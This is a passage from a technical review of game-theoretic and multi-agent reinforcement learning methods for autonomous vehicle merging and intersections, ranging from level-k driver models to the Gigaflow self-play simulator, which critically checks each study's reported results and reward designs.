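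This is reasonable for a car that is already drifting across a lane line. It is less convincing for a car that is about to start a new manoeuvre, because its motion so far doesn't show what it plans to do. The driver will then react later than the model predicts. The delay does little harm if the car is backing up to give way, but if it is cutting in, a driver who is closing at 5 m/s and reacts one second late uses up 5 metres of the gap.

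### Drivers who think a few steps ahead

Human drivers also don't optimise exactly. The learning step allows for this, but the planner then assumes the driver will make the single best response. Sadigh accepts the criticism, suggests planning over a range of likely responses instead, and concedes that the model would fail against an adversarial driver. Even so, people in the study moved in the predicted direction, though the prediction was imperfect. Later models describe the driver differently.

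Level-k reasoning assumes that a driver thinks a fixed number of steps ahead. Lin and Tian list it as a way to approximate drivers' limited rationality. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, such as holding speed. A level-1 driver plays the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver plays the best response to a level-1 driver, and so on.

At the two-car junction from the first section, each car's best move is the opposite of the other's. A level-0 driver goes, and a level-1 driver expects that and yields. A level-2 driver expects the other car to yield and goes, and a level-3 driver yields. A level-1 and a level-2 driver pass without conflict, but two level-1 drivers both wait and two level-2 drivers collide. If level-0 drivers yielded instead, every level's choice would reverse.

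Level-k reasoning takes little computation because it stops after a few steps and does not require the two drivers' beliefs to agree. But an autonomous car has to estimate the other driver's level. If it mistakes a level-2 driver for a level-1 driver, both cars go at the same time.

### Drivers who make mistakes

Another approach keeps the idea of equilibrium but lets the players make errors. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, model a car turning left across an oncoming one. The turning car can change its speed by −1, 0 or 1 m/s², and the oncoming car by −2 to 2 m/s² in steps of 1. Each payoff combines safety, efficiency and traffic rules. Each driver then chooses action $i$ with probability

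$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda E_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda E_j)},$$

where $E_i$ is the action's expected payoff, given the other driver's probabilities. When both drivers' probabilities fit each other in this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. The number $\lambda$ measures how rational the driver is. At 0 the driver chooses at random, and as it grows the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. With two options, one worth 2 more than the other, a driver with $\lambda = 1$ picks the better one 88% of the time, and a driver with $\lambda = 0.5$ picks it 73% of the time.

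A neural network learned the payoff weights and a value of $\lambda$ for each distance from the point where the paths cross. Oncoming drivers became more rational as they approached this point, while turning drivers were most rational about 12 metres from it.

The data came from 132 minutes of drone recordings at two Florida intersections with traffic lights, where drivers turning left on green must find a gap in oncoming traffic. Lian and colleagues extracted 819 frames with a conflict between two cars. Each frame covers a thirtieth of a second, so the frames come from far fewer than 819 turns. On the frames held back for testing, the model matched 78.8% of turning drivers' choices and 78.5% of oncoming drivers' choices, compared with 33% and 20% for random guessing. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Lian and colleagues kept the version of the network that scored best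 on the test data.

They then let the model drive both cars in 1,000 simulated encounters and compared it with a Nash version and a version that kept its initial, unlearned settings.

| Model | Collisions | Average time for both cars to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, learned | 19 | 9.11 s |
| Quantal response, initial settings | 15 | 9.17 s |
| Nash | 23 | 10.20 s |

Almost all of the time saved over the Nash version was there before any learning. The differences in collisions are too small to mean much, and a collision rate of about 2% would be unacceptable in a car. No human drove in these runs, so they show how the model behaves against itself.

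The motion is also smooth partly because each simulated car, when far from the crossing point, mostly applies the probability-weighted average of its possible accelerations. In one example, the oncoming car's most likely action was to brake at 2 m/s², with a probability of 29%, but the average over all five actions was a deceleration of only about 0.3 m/s². Real drivers who are torn between braking hard and speeding up do one or the other, so the average may be an action that no driver would take.

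### When influence becomes aggression

A planner that can predict that a driver will brake can exploit that reaction. Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, who had also worked on the 2016 planner, raised this objection in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They observed that cars that treat driving as a game had started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. Better models of people make this behavior worse if the car's reward covers only its own safety and progress.

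Their remedy is to add the other driver's inconvenience to the car's cost:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \kappa \max\{0,\ C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

$C_H$ is the human's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the human's cost under some better alternative, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on the human's extra cost. The car is not rewarded for making the human better off than in the alternative.

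In simulation, a car with $\kappa = 0$ merged into a small gap and made the human brake. With a higher $\kappa$, it left a larger gap, or merged behind the human if the human was travelling faster. When turning left, the selfish car went immediately, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until the human had passed.

The choice of alternative can matter as much as the weight. Sun and colleagues simulated a human turning right into the path of an autonomous car that was driving straight. When they measured the human's inconvenience against a world where the car was absent or helped the human, the car slowed down and let the human go. When they measured it against a world where the car held its speed, the car went first, because the human would have had to wait anyway. The choice of alternative therefore works much like a right-of-way rule.

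To see whether people drive this way, Sun and colleagues fitted rewards with and without the courtesy term to 100 recorded lane changes on a California interstate and tested them on 53 others. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This helps predict how people drive, but they caution that a courtesy weight copied from human drivers may not be the one we want in an autonomous car.

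Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes the same trade-off as an angle $\varphi$. A person with angle $\varphi$ maximises $\cos\varphi$ times their own reward plus $\sin\varphi$ times the other person's. At 0° they are selfish, and at 45° they weigh both rewards equally. In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT used it to model drivers in lane merges and unprotected left turns. Their planner estimates each driver's angle from their behaviour and solves a game using the estimates. This reduced the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

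The weight a car gives to another driver's delay can change who yields. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left as another approaches. If it turns now, the oncoming driver has to brake and loses 3 seconds. If it waits, it loses 2 seconds. Turning is better when $3\sin\varphi < 2\cos\varphi$, which means $\varphi$ is below about 34°. A selfish car ($\varphi = 0°$) turns, and one that weighs both delays equally ($\varphi = 45°$) waits. If a long line of traffic would make it wait 5 seconds, the limit rises to about 59° and the equal-weight car turns too.

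The oncoming driver faces the reverse choice and gives way only if $2\sin\varphi > 3\cos\varphi$, or above about 56°. With the original delays, two selfish drivers both go and collide. Courtesy prevents the collision in this example, because two drivers at 45° agree that the oncoming one goes first. Too much courtesy brings back mutual yielding, and two drivers at 60° each wait for the other.

People don't seem to want an autonomous car that always gives way. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used virtual reality to study intersections where it was unclear who should yield. It compared a car that always yielded, one that never did, and one that responded to the other driver as people usually do. Drivers had better experiences with the responsive car.

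## Multi-agent reinforcement learning for highway on-ramp merging

The planners in the previous section work out, at every step, how one car's move will change one driver's response. On a busy ramp, several autonomous cars may be merging or making room at once, and they can learn beforehand to coordinate. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues built such a system in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021; journal version 2023). They knew of no earlier multi-agent method for ramp merging, and later studies cite theirs as a starting point and borrow parts of it.

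The simulated road is 520 metres long, with one main lane and a 100-metre merge lane. Autonomous cars and simulated human drivers start on both lanes at 25 to 27 m/s. There are three traffic levels: easy, with 2 to 6 vehicles, medium, with 4 to 8, and hard, with 7 to 11. About half of the vehicles are autonomous.

### What the cars observe, do and earn

Each autonomous car observes the five nearest vehicles within 150 metres. For each one, it receives a flag for whether the vehicle is present, and the vehicle's relative position and speed along and across the road. Every 0.2 seconds, the car picks one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, cruise, speed up or slow down. Conventional controllers turn this choice into steering and throttle.

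The reward at each step is $200\,r_c + r_s + 4\,r_h + 4\,r_m$, where

- $r_c$ is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise;
- $r_s = (v-10)/20$, capped at 1, rewards speed $v$ in m/s;
- $r_h = \log(d/1.2v)$ rewards keeping more than 1.2 seconds behind the car in front, which is $d$ metres ahead;
- $r_m = -\exp(-(x-100)^2/1000)$ penalises a car for still being on the merge lane after $x$ metres.

At 20 m/s, a 1.2-second headway is 24 metres. A 25-metre gap gives $r_h$ = +0.04, and a 15-metre gap gives −0.47, or −1.88 after weighting. The collision penalty therefore equals the weighted headway penalty for 106 steps at 15 metres, which is longer than a 100-step episode.

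The waiting term is meant to prevent standstills. Its weighted penalty is 0.3 per step halfway along the merge lane, 2.7 at 80 metres and 4 at the end. Before discounting, the total penalty for ten seconds stuck at the end equals the penalty for a crash.

Under the printed reward formula, a car at 20 m/s with a fixed gap gains 0.05 for speed by driving 1 m/s faster but loses 0.2 for headway, so on these two terms alone it always gains by slowing down. The trained cars still averaged well over 20 m/s, so something must offset this, perhaps a cap on the headway term in the code.

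Chen and colleagues also varied the collision weight in medium traffic. With a weight of 10, 10% of runs ended in a collision and the average speed was 24.8 m/s. No runs ended in a collision with weights of 200 or 10,000, and the average speeds were 24.1 m/s and 23.6 m/s respectively.

### One network and a local reward

All the autonomous cars run the same neural network, whether they are merging or already on the main lane. Each car's experience improves the shared policy, and the number of cars can change without any redesign. In the actor-critic algorithm used, one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the expected return from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if its result was better than the critic's estimate.

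A car trained only on its own reward has little incentive to make room for others. Giving every car the average reward of the whole group creates that incentive, but a car then can't easily tell how its own actions affected the average, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Chen and colleagues compromise by giving each car the average of its own reward and those of its neighbours.

Suppose a main-lane car slows from 25 to 21 m/s, losing 0.2 per step in speed reward, and this lets a car 80 metres along the merge lane move over and avoid a penalty of 2.7. If rewards are averaged over neighbours and these two cars have no others, the main-lane car's averaged reward rises by 1.25. Averaged over a group of six cars, it would rise by only 0.42, combined with any changes in the other four cars' rewards. In training, the group average worked acceptably in easy and medium traffic but failed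 in hard traffic, where the evaluation reward stayed below zero.

The average reward covers only the learning cars, since simulated human drivers receive no reward. An autonomous car therefore gains nothing directly by letting a human merge, whereas the courtesy term of Sun and colleagues accounts for the human driver's inconvenience.

Two other techniques speed up learning. Action masking gives invalid actions, such as changing into a lane that doesn't exist or accelerating beyond the top speed, a probability of almost zero. Curriculum learning trains the network on easier traffic before the hard task. With the curriculum, cars averaged 22 m/s during training, compared with 18 m/s when training started from scratch.

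### The safety supervisor

Masking does not stop a car from hitting another one. For that, Chen and colleagues added a supervisor that checks every action before the car carries it out. Checking all combinations would take too long, because six cars with five actions each have 15,625. The supervisor instead handles the cars one at a time:

1. It ranks the autonomous cars by urgency. Cars on the merge lane rank higher, more so near its end, and so do cars that follow closely.
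2. It takes the highest-ranked car and predicts the paths of that car and its neighbours for several steps ahead. It assumes that lower-ranked autonomous cars repeat their last action.
3. If two paths come too close, it replaces the car's action with the one that leaves the largest safety margin.
4. It fixes that car's path and moves on to the next.

For six cars this means at most 30 candidate actions. With an eight-step prediction, a decision in hard traffic took about 28 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues propose running the supervisor on a roadside computer that receives each car's intended action by radio. Their system adds online optimisation to a pretrained policy.

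The table gives the collision rate and average speed in testing. Chen and colleagues trained the existing multi-agent algorithms MAA2C, MAACKTR and MAPPO with the group-average reward.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 3%, 22.1 m/s | 3%, 19.7 m/s | 40%, 21.0 m/s |
| MAA2C | 2%, 21.0 m/s | 8%, 19.3 m/s | 52%, 19.7 m/s |
| MAACKTR | 8%, 24.7 m/s | 12%, 21.9 m/s | 18%, 18.2 m/s |
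| MAPPO | 0%, 25.7 m/s | 2%, 24.0 m/s | 34%, 22.4 m/s |
| Chen and colleagues, no supervisor | 0%, 23.5 m/s | 7%, 20.3 m/s | 16%, 21.7 m/s |
| Chen and colleagues, with supervisor | 0%, 25.7 m/s | 0%, 24.1 m/s | 0%, 22.7 m/s |

(For the last entry under "easy", a second table gives 27.7 m/s.)

The supervisor accounts for most of the advantage. Without it, the method's collision rate in hard traffic is about the same as MAACKTR's, though its cars drive faster. None of the rival methods had a supervisor, though its design would have allowed adding one to them. The model predictive controller was also at a disadvantage because it weighed collision avoidance against other goals instead of treating it as a hard constraint.

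The supervisor also raised speeds. Chen and colleagues explain that it prevents early crashes, which cut training episodes short, so the cars learn more from each episode. They used it in both training and testing, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from a better policy and how much from the supervisor's checks during testing.

The collision rate depends heavily on how many steps ahead the supervisor predicts. In hard traffic, it was 14% with three steps, 3% with six and zero with seven to nine. With twelve or more it rose again to 5%, because errors in predicting the human drivers accumulate. Each figure comes from 30 test episodes with each of three random seeds. If that makes 90 runs, a result of no collisions is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

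### The simulated human drivers

The human drivers in these tests follow two formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, sets a driver's acceleration from the car in front:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right], \qquad d^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\ vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $d$ the gap, $\Delta v$ the closing speed, $T$ the preferred time headway, $s_0$ the minimum gap, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable deceleration. The driver accelerates towards $v_0$ on an open road and brakes as the gap falls below the desired gap $d^*$.

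Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) list typical settings in *Trust-MARL*: $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $T$ = 1.2 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1 m/s² and $b$ = 1.5 m/s². With these settings, if a car cuts in 15 metres ahead of a driver and both are travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap is 26 metres and the driver brakes at 2.2 m/s². If the car cutting in is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to 67 metres and the formula gives braking of 19 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road. Unless the simulator limits braking, the driver will therefore avoid a collision after almost any bad merge.

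The second formula, MOBIL (for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"), determines when a driver changes lanes. A driver does so if the new follower would not have to brake too hard and if the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor times the change in acceleration for the cars behind, exceeds a threshold. With Pan and colleagues' politeness factor of 0.2 and threshold of 0.3 m/s², a driver who gains 0.5 m/s² will change lanes if the new follower loses 0.8 m/s², but not if the follower loses 1.2 m/s².

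These drivers react instantly, never look away and never misjudge a gap. A main-lane driver under the Intelligent Driver Model also ignores a car on the ramp until it is directly ahead, so nobody slows early to let it in or speeds up to shut it out. Those behaviours make real merging difficult. MOBIL drivers on the ramp don't account for the end of their lane and sometimes hold up traffic there, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

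The supervisor also predicts human drivers with the same two formulas that control them in the simulator, which adds only 5% random noise. The zero collision rates therefore show that the supervisor works when it has a nearly exact model of everyone else, which a real supervisor would not have. The learned policy that Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues tested at intersections likewise failed often once the other cars stopped reacting.

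Even the baseline collision rate depends on the simulator. Chen and colleagues assume that cars driven by these formulas almost never hit each other, but Pan and colleagues used the same formulas in another simulator and report a 10.5% collision rate in their heaviest traffic with no autonomous cars. Comparing collision rates across studies therefore means little, though comparisons within a study are still useful.

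### Choosing whose reward counts

*To Cooperate or Not*, a 2024 paper by D. Wang, G. Xu and Z. Wu, compares cooperative and non-cooperative learners on ramps. According to Pan and colleagues, it concludes that the better choice depends on the traffic and the goal. Later systems adjust how much a car cooperates, either while it drives or during training.

In Trust-MARL, each connected car keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each neighbour, starting at 0.5. After each interaction, the car multiplies the score by 0.4, then adds 0.6 if the neighbour's behaviour helped it reach its goal. If the score is at least 0.4, the car treats the encounter as a cooperative game and takes its neighbours' rewards into account, giving them more weight as trust rises. Below 0.4, it considers only its own reward.

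One helpful act raises trust from 0.5 to 0.8, and the neighbours' rewards then make up two thirds of the car's own reward. One unhelpful act lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.2, and the car's reward then excludes theirs. With these settings, trust is at least 0.6 after any helpful act and at most 0.4 after any unhelpful one, so the latest act almost always determines which game the car plays.

Pan and colleagues tested Trust-MARL in a simulation of a 10-kilometre, two-lane highway with a ramp. In their heaviest traffic, with every vehicle connected and autonomous, the collision rate was 5.2% for fixed rules, 4% for learners that did not cooperate, about 3.2% for a trust-based game without learning and 2.5% for Trust-MARL. Average travel time was 780 seconds under fixed rules and 700 under Trust-MARL. When the share of autonomous cars dropped suddenly, for example from 70% to 30%, traffic flow recovered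 in 410 seconds with Trust-MARL, compared with 820 for the non-cooperative learners.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from trust. The ablation study lists a 1.2% "reduction" in collisions for the full system and 2.1% for game theory alone, but the text treats the 1.2% as the remaining collision rate. According to the text, the full system also cut travel time by 3.8%, and by the same reading game theory alone cut it by 6.8%. The traffic was also light. The heaviest steady flow was 900 vehicles an hour, 720 of them on two main lanes, or one car every ten seconds in each lane. A real highway lane can carry roughly 2,000 an hour.

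Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the reward in another way in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*. They studied a highway that loses a quarter or half of its lanes, which creates a merge much like a ramp's. All the connected cars share one reward, which gives more weight to the cars doing worst. A car with reward $r$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-r/\tau)$, and the "temperature" $\tau$ falls from 2 to 0.05 during the first half of training. For two cars with rewards of −0.1 and −1, the worse-off car starts with 61% of the weight and ends with practically all of it. The cars learn general driving early on and later concentrate on whichever cars are stuck. Starting $\tau$ at 0.05 made training unstable.

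The policy also handles connected cars, which share their last decision by radio, separately from human drivers, whose intentions it has to infer from past movement. The simulated humans included aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in different mixtures.

Liu, Cai and colleagues trained the policy with 25 vehicles, 10 of them connected, then tested it zero-shot on a new road with different numbers of vehicles and mixtures of drivers. They counted "safety-critical events", which include collisions, near misses and emergency braking. With a quarter of the lanes closed, no such events occurred under the policy in any of the five new settings, while their probability in all-human traffic was 4 to 8%.

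The results were weaker with half the lanes closed. With 30 vehicles, 30% of them connected, the policy raised average speed from 9.3 to 14.4 m/s but left the probability of a safety-critical event at 20%, the same as in all-human traffic. With 40 vehicles, 20% of them connected, the probability fell from 19% to about 9%. Oddly, the denser case was safer, and the spread in the 30-vehicle case was 10 percentage points, so neither figure is very reliable.

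### Radio: more information, and lost messages

Radio communication can help because cars that decide separately may choose conflicting moves. In *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schester and Ortiz (2024) cite earlier work on two-car merges, which found that no controller can rule out every collision if the cars neither coordinate nor share a decision-maker. Their own learned controllers came close to an idealised optimum, which itself allows some collisions.

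*Z-Merge*, by Ibork, Won and Das (2026), gives cars information from beyond their surroundings. A roadside unit collects data from all vehicles and reports the average speed and density before the merge, at the merge and on the ramp, along with the length of any queues. The cars can change lanes, accelerate or brake, or set a following gap of 5 to 20 metres. Ibork and colleagues reuse the waiting penalty of Chen and colleagues. They compared the system with a learned controller that has the same kinds of action but no roadside summary, and with one that only adjusts gaps. The table gives the share of ramp vehicles that merged without stopping or crashing, and then the share of autonomous cars that collided.

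| Autonomous share | Z-Merge | No roadside summary | Gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5%, 6.3% | 17.5%, 6.3% | 16.4%, 0% |
| 20% | 51.2%, 5.0% | 38.8%, 5.0% | 28.2%, 0.1% |
| 60% | 93.3%, 2.7% | 82.6%, 6.2% | 59.4%, 0.1% |

When only 5% of vehicles are autonomous, the roadside information makes no difference, probably because too few cars can act on it, but at 60% it helps considerably. The accompanying text gives the middle controller's collision rates as 21.2% at the lowest share and 4.5% at the highest, which doesn't match the table. The simulated demand was 3,600 vehicles an hour in each main lane, more than a real lane can carry, which partly explains the low success rates.

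The controller that only adjusts gaps is by far both the safest and the slowest. At a 60% share, traffic averaged 9.1 m/s with it and 23.3 m/s with Z-Merge. Z-Merge's reward may partly explain its collisions. As printed, its safety term is −1 for a collision but −12/D for a car $D$ metres away in the target lane, which is −2 at 6 metres, so a close pass is penalised more than a crash. The reward also maps every term to between −1 and 1 before weighting, so that no single term dominates. Chen and colleagues instead made collisions outweigh everything else.

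Radio links delay and lose messages. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) included random delays in training so that the policy would not depend on perfect timing. The cars also used a control barrier function, the kind of safety filter described earlier, to override unsafe actions. This filter intervened in 18.7% of cases when the cars could not communicate and in 11.4% when they could. On physical vehicles, the policy remained stable with delays that differed from those in training. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) addresses the related problem of faulty observations.

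*SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) tested how losing messages about each other's intentions affects cars at intersections, pairing each run with one that had the same starting conditions and no lost messages. Losing 10% to 50% of the messages, or delaying them by up to 180 milliseconds, hardly changed collisions, completed crossings or crossing times. This may be because the messages are repeated. At 50% loss, a car misses five in a row only about 3% of the time. Lost messages matter most when two cars request the same space at the same moment, and averages over many crossings can hide such cases.

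### When training reaches an equilibrium

None of these systems has a proof that its cars will settle on compatible behaviour, and they may not, because all the cars learn at once. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu (2026) look for conditions under which the cars do settle. Yan and Liu extend the potential games used for the scale-model cars from a single decision to a whole drive.

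Let $J_i$ be car $i$'s expected discounted return. The game is a Markov potential game if there is one function $\Phi$ of all the cars' policies such that, whenever car $i$ alone changes its policy,

$$\Delta J_i = \Delta \Phi,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the new policy causes.

When each car adjusts its policy in the direction that most improves its own return, it then also increases $\Phi$. Earlier theorems guarantee that, given such a function, this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium if every state has some chance of occurring and the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state.

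Yan and Liu give two conditions for a game to have this property. First, as in the single-decision game, each car's reward must combine terms of its own with terms that are equal for both cars in a pair. Second, a car's next position and speed must depend only on its own current state and action. They had already applied the same conditions to a three-car intersection in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

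The proof has a gap. It assumes that a change in one car's policy leaves the other cars' trajectories unchanged, because each car moves according to its own controls. But the policies in the theorem respond to the state of all the cars, so the others may choose different controls. Suppose a ramp car switches to merging earlier and gains 1 in speed reward. A main-lane car brakes in response, which lowers that car's reward by 0.5. The ramp car's return rises by 1 but the shared function rises by only 0.5, so the equation fails.

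The argument does work if each car's policy depends only on its own position and speed, as when every car commits to a plan in advance. The scale-model controllers avoid the problem this way, because they compare fixed accelerations. But a merging policy that ignored the other cars would be of little use, and the guarantee doesn't cover policies that react to them.

The policy Yan and Liu tested also differs from the kind in the theorem. It is a single neural network shared by all the cars and trained directly to maximise $\Phi$, so the cars are in effect cooperating. Even a valid proof would guarantee only some equilibrium, and there can be several, as the two-car junction showed.

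In tests, one car merged into a lane with eight others in 500 random situations, repeated for five training runs. It never collided or failed to merge, whether the other cars used the learned policy or the Intelligent Driver Model. Yan and Liu also trained a single car alone among Intelligent Driver Model traffic with the same reward. That car collided more often, drove less smoothly, and seemed to have overfitted to its training situations. This supports the suspicion that learning only among rule-following drivers produces a fragile policy.

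## Gigaflow: learning to drive by self-play in simulation

Most of the ramp policies in the previous section learned among simulated human drivers that follow fixed formulas. Self-play replaces these drivers with copies or variants of the policy being trained, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to driving on a far larger scale than earlier work. In its simulator, Gigaflow, a policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Training used no recordings of human drivers. At the paper's estimate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

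### The simulated world

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The researchers made the roads by stretching, shearing and mirroring eight synthetic maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, into 128 variants. The program places vehicles at random and gives each a random destination, with up to three waypoints on the way. Merges, jams and crowded roundabouts are unscripted and arise because the routes conflict. In a fifth of the episodes every traffic light is off, so the cars have to work out among themselves who goes first at each junction.

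Every 0.3 seconds, each road user chooses one of 12 actions, each of which combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. It observes the nearby road, its own motion, and the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 of the nearest road users. It does not observe their acceleration or destinations. The policy also has no memory, so a car can react to another car's current position and speed, but not to a hesitation two seconds earlier.

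One policy controls every road user, from pedestrian-sized bodies to seven-metre trucks. It has three million parameters, and the critic, which is used only in training, has another three million. The policy does no search or planning on the vehicle, so nearly all the computation happens during training.

### Random rewards and hidden goals

Each road user maximises its own reward. Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1, and a collision at speed $v$ (in m/s) costs

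$$\alpha + 0.1\,v,$$

where the simulator draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 3 for each road user in each episode. At 5 m/s, a crash costs the most careful driver 3.5 and the least careful driver 0.5, which is only half of what one waypoint earns. The simulator also randomises the penalties for leaving the road, crossing the stop line at a red light, accelerating harshly and reversing, as well as the preferred position in the lane. The resulting traffic includes cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the flow.

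The network receives its own car's reward weights as inputs, but not those of other cars. An engineer can therefore make the trained policy drive cautiously by entering cautious weights, without retraining it. During training, a car at a junction cannot know whether the other driver is heading across its path or how much that driver minds a crash. This is close to the full game that Sadigh and colleagues set aside as too computationally demanding to solve. Gigaflow does not solve that game either, but its policy learns what works on average from many encounters with many kinds of driver, and it can correct itself every 0.3 seconds. The random weights probably also prevent some standoffs, because two cars that arrive level with each other rarely have identical preferences, unlike the scale-model cars with the Nash controller.

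Gigaflow's reward has no term for letting another car in, unlike the shared rewards of Chen and colleagues. A car makes room only because a crash or a jam would reduce its own reward too. A small penalty that builds up over time stops while the car is stationary, so waiting loses little reward. Driving forwards at more than 2.5 m/s earns 0.0025 a second, which the researchers found makes policies better at avoiding gridlock. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%. They also limited red lights to ten seconds, because a longer wait might have taught law-abiding cars to run the light.

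Gigaflow deliberately makes some simulated drivers drive badly. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Gigaflow discards these drivers' experience, but the other drivers have to learn to drive safely around them.

### Proximal policy optimisation and the filter

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is an actor-critic method like the one for the ramp cars. After each batch of driving, it computes an advantage $A$ for every action, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. It then changes the policy to increase

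$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip function keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a car entered a gap with probability 10% and it went well. Raising that probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the car has gathered fresh experience. This limits how much one lucky merge can change the policy. Since every other driver runs the same network, it should also make the traffic around each learner change more slowly.

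Most steps of driving barely change the network. A car on a straight, empty road, for example, does about as well as the critic predicted, so its advantage is close to zero. Gigaflow therefore discards every step whose absolute advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest one. If that average is 2, the cutoff is 0.02, so Gigaflow discards an uneventful step with an advantage of 0.005 and keeps a step that led to a crash.

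The filter removes about 80% of all steps, and over 90% early in training. It raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. It also improved the policies, which surprised the researchers. In runs with about a third of the full computing budget, policies trained without it levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of their destinations in time.

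### How merging appeared

To see when skills appeared, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a highway and let the policy drive every car towards the bottleneck, 100 times at each stage of training. The table gives training steps as driving time, at 0.3 seconds a step.

| Training steps | Driving time | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 1 year | Left their lanes and crashed |
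| $10^9$ | 10 years | Avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through |
| $5 \times 10^9$ | 48 years | Began to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| $10^{10}$ | 95 years | Sometimes merged from the leftmost lane |
| $10^{11}$ | 950 years | All got through without incident |

In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, with no traffic lights. Early in training, only the cars turning right succeeded. Cars making unprotected left turns and U-turns succeeded later, and by the end of the full run, after $10^{12}$ steps, all the cars got through reliably in 1,000 attempts.

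The same policy controlled every car in both tests, so they show that copies can coordinate with one another, but not whether a human driver would open the gap that a copy opens. The most quoted result, an average of 3 million km between incidents, has the same limitation. For that test the researchers put 50 copies on each map, gave them all cautious weights, removed the noise from the vehicles' motion and let them decide 15 times a second. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with other people rather than copies of themselves.

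### Benchmark results

The researchers then ran the policy zero-shot on three public closed-loop benchmarks. CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long and include staged hazards. nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recorded traffic and last 8 to 15 seconds. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 to 94 | 99 |
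| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.2 |

Most of the earlier leading methods were trained or hand-tuned for one benchmark, so a single policy that beats them all is a strong result. The researchers calculated the Waymax score with their own formula because that benchmark has no overall score.

The recorded scenarios take their starting positions from recordings, but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model then control the other cars, so the abstract overstates the test when it describes driving "amidst human drivers". On a separate test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recordings themselves and 0.50 for a policy that leaves every vehicle parked.

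### Who was at fault

On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each one and blamed the policy for none:

- nine followed from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car;
- in four, a pedestrian on a fixed path walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving;
- in two, another vehicle ran a red light.

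On Waymax, the Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attributed about 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated drivers, such as swerving into the car, and 78 to scenarios that began during a collision. They judged the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

The researchers who built the policy made these judgements without an outside reviewer, though they published videos of every case. Some of their reasoning has independent support. Waymax records collisions in 0.61% of scenarios even when it replays the original human drivers, compared with 0.43% for the policy, so the data must contain many false collisions. nuPlan's automatic rule assigned fault more harshly than the researchers did. The policy scored 98.4% for avoiding at-fault collisions, which would mean about 18 failures if each counted in full. The manual review included only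 15 collisions, so the two figures probably come from different runs. Whether a careful human could have avoided some of the 104 swerving cars is also a matter of opinion.

### An attempt in Tartu

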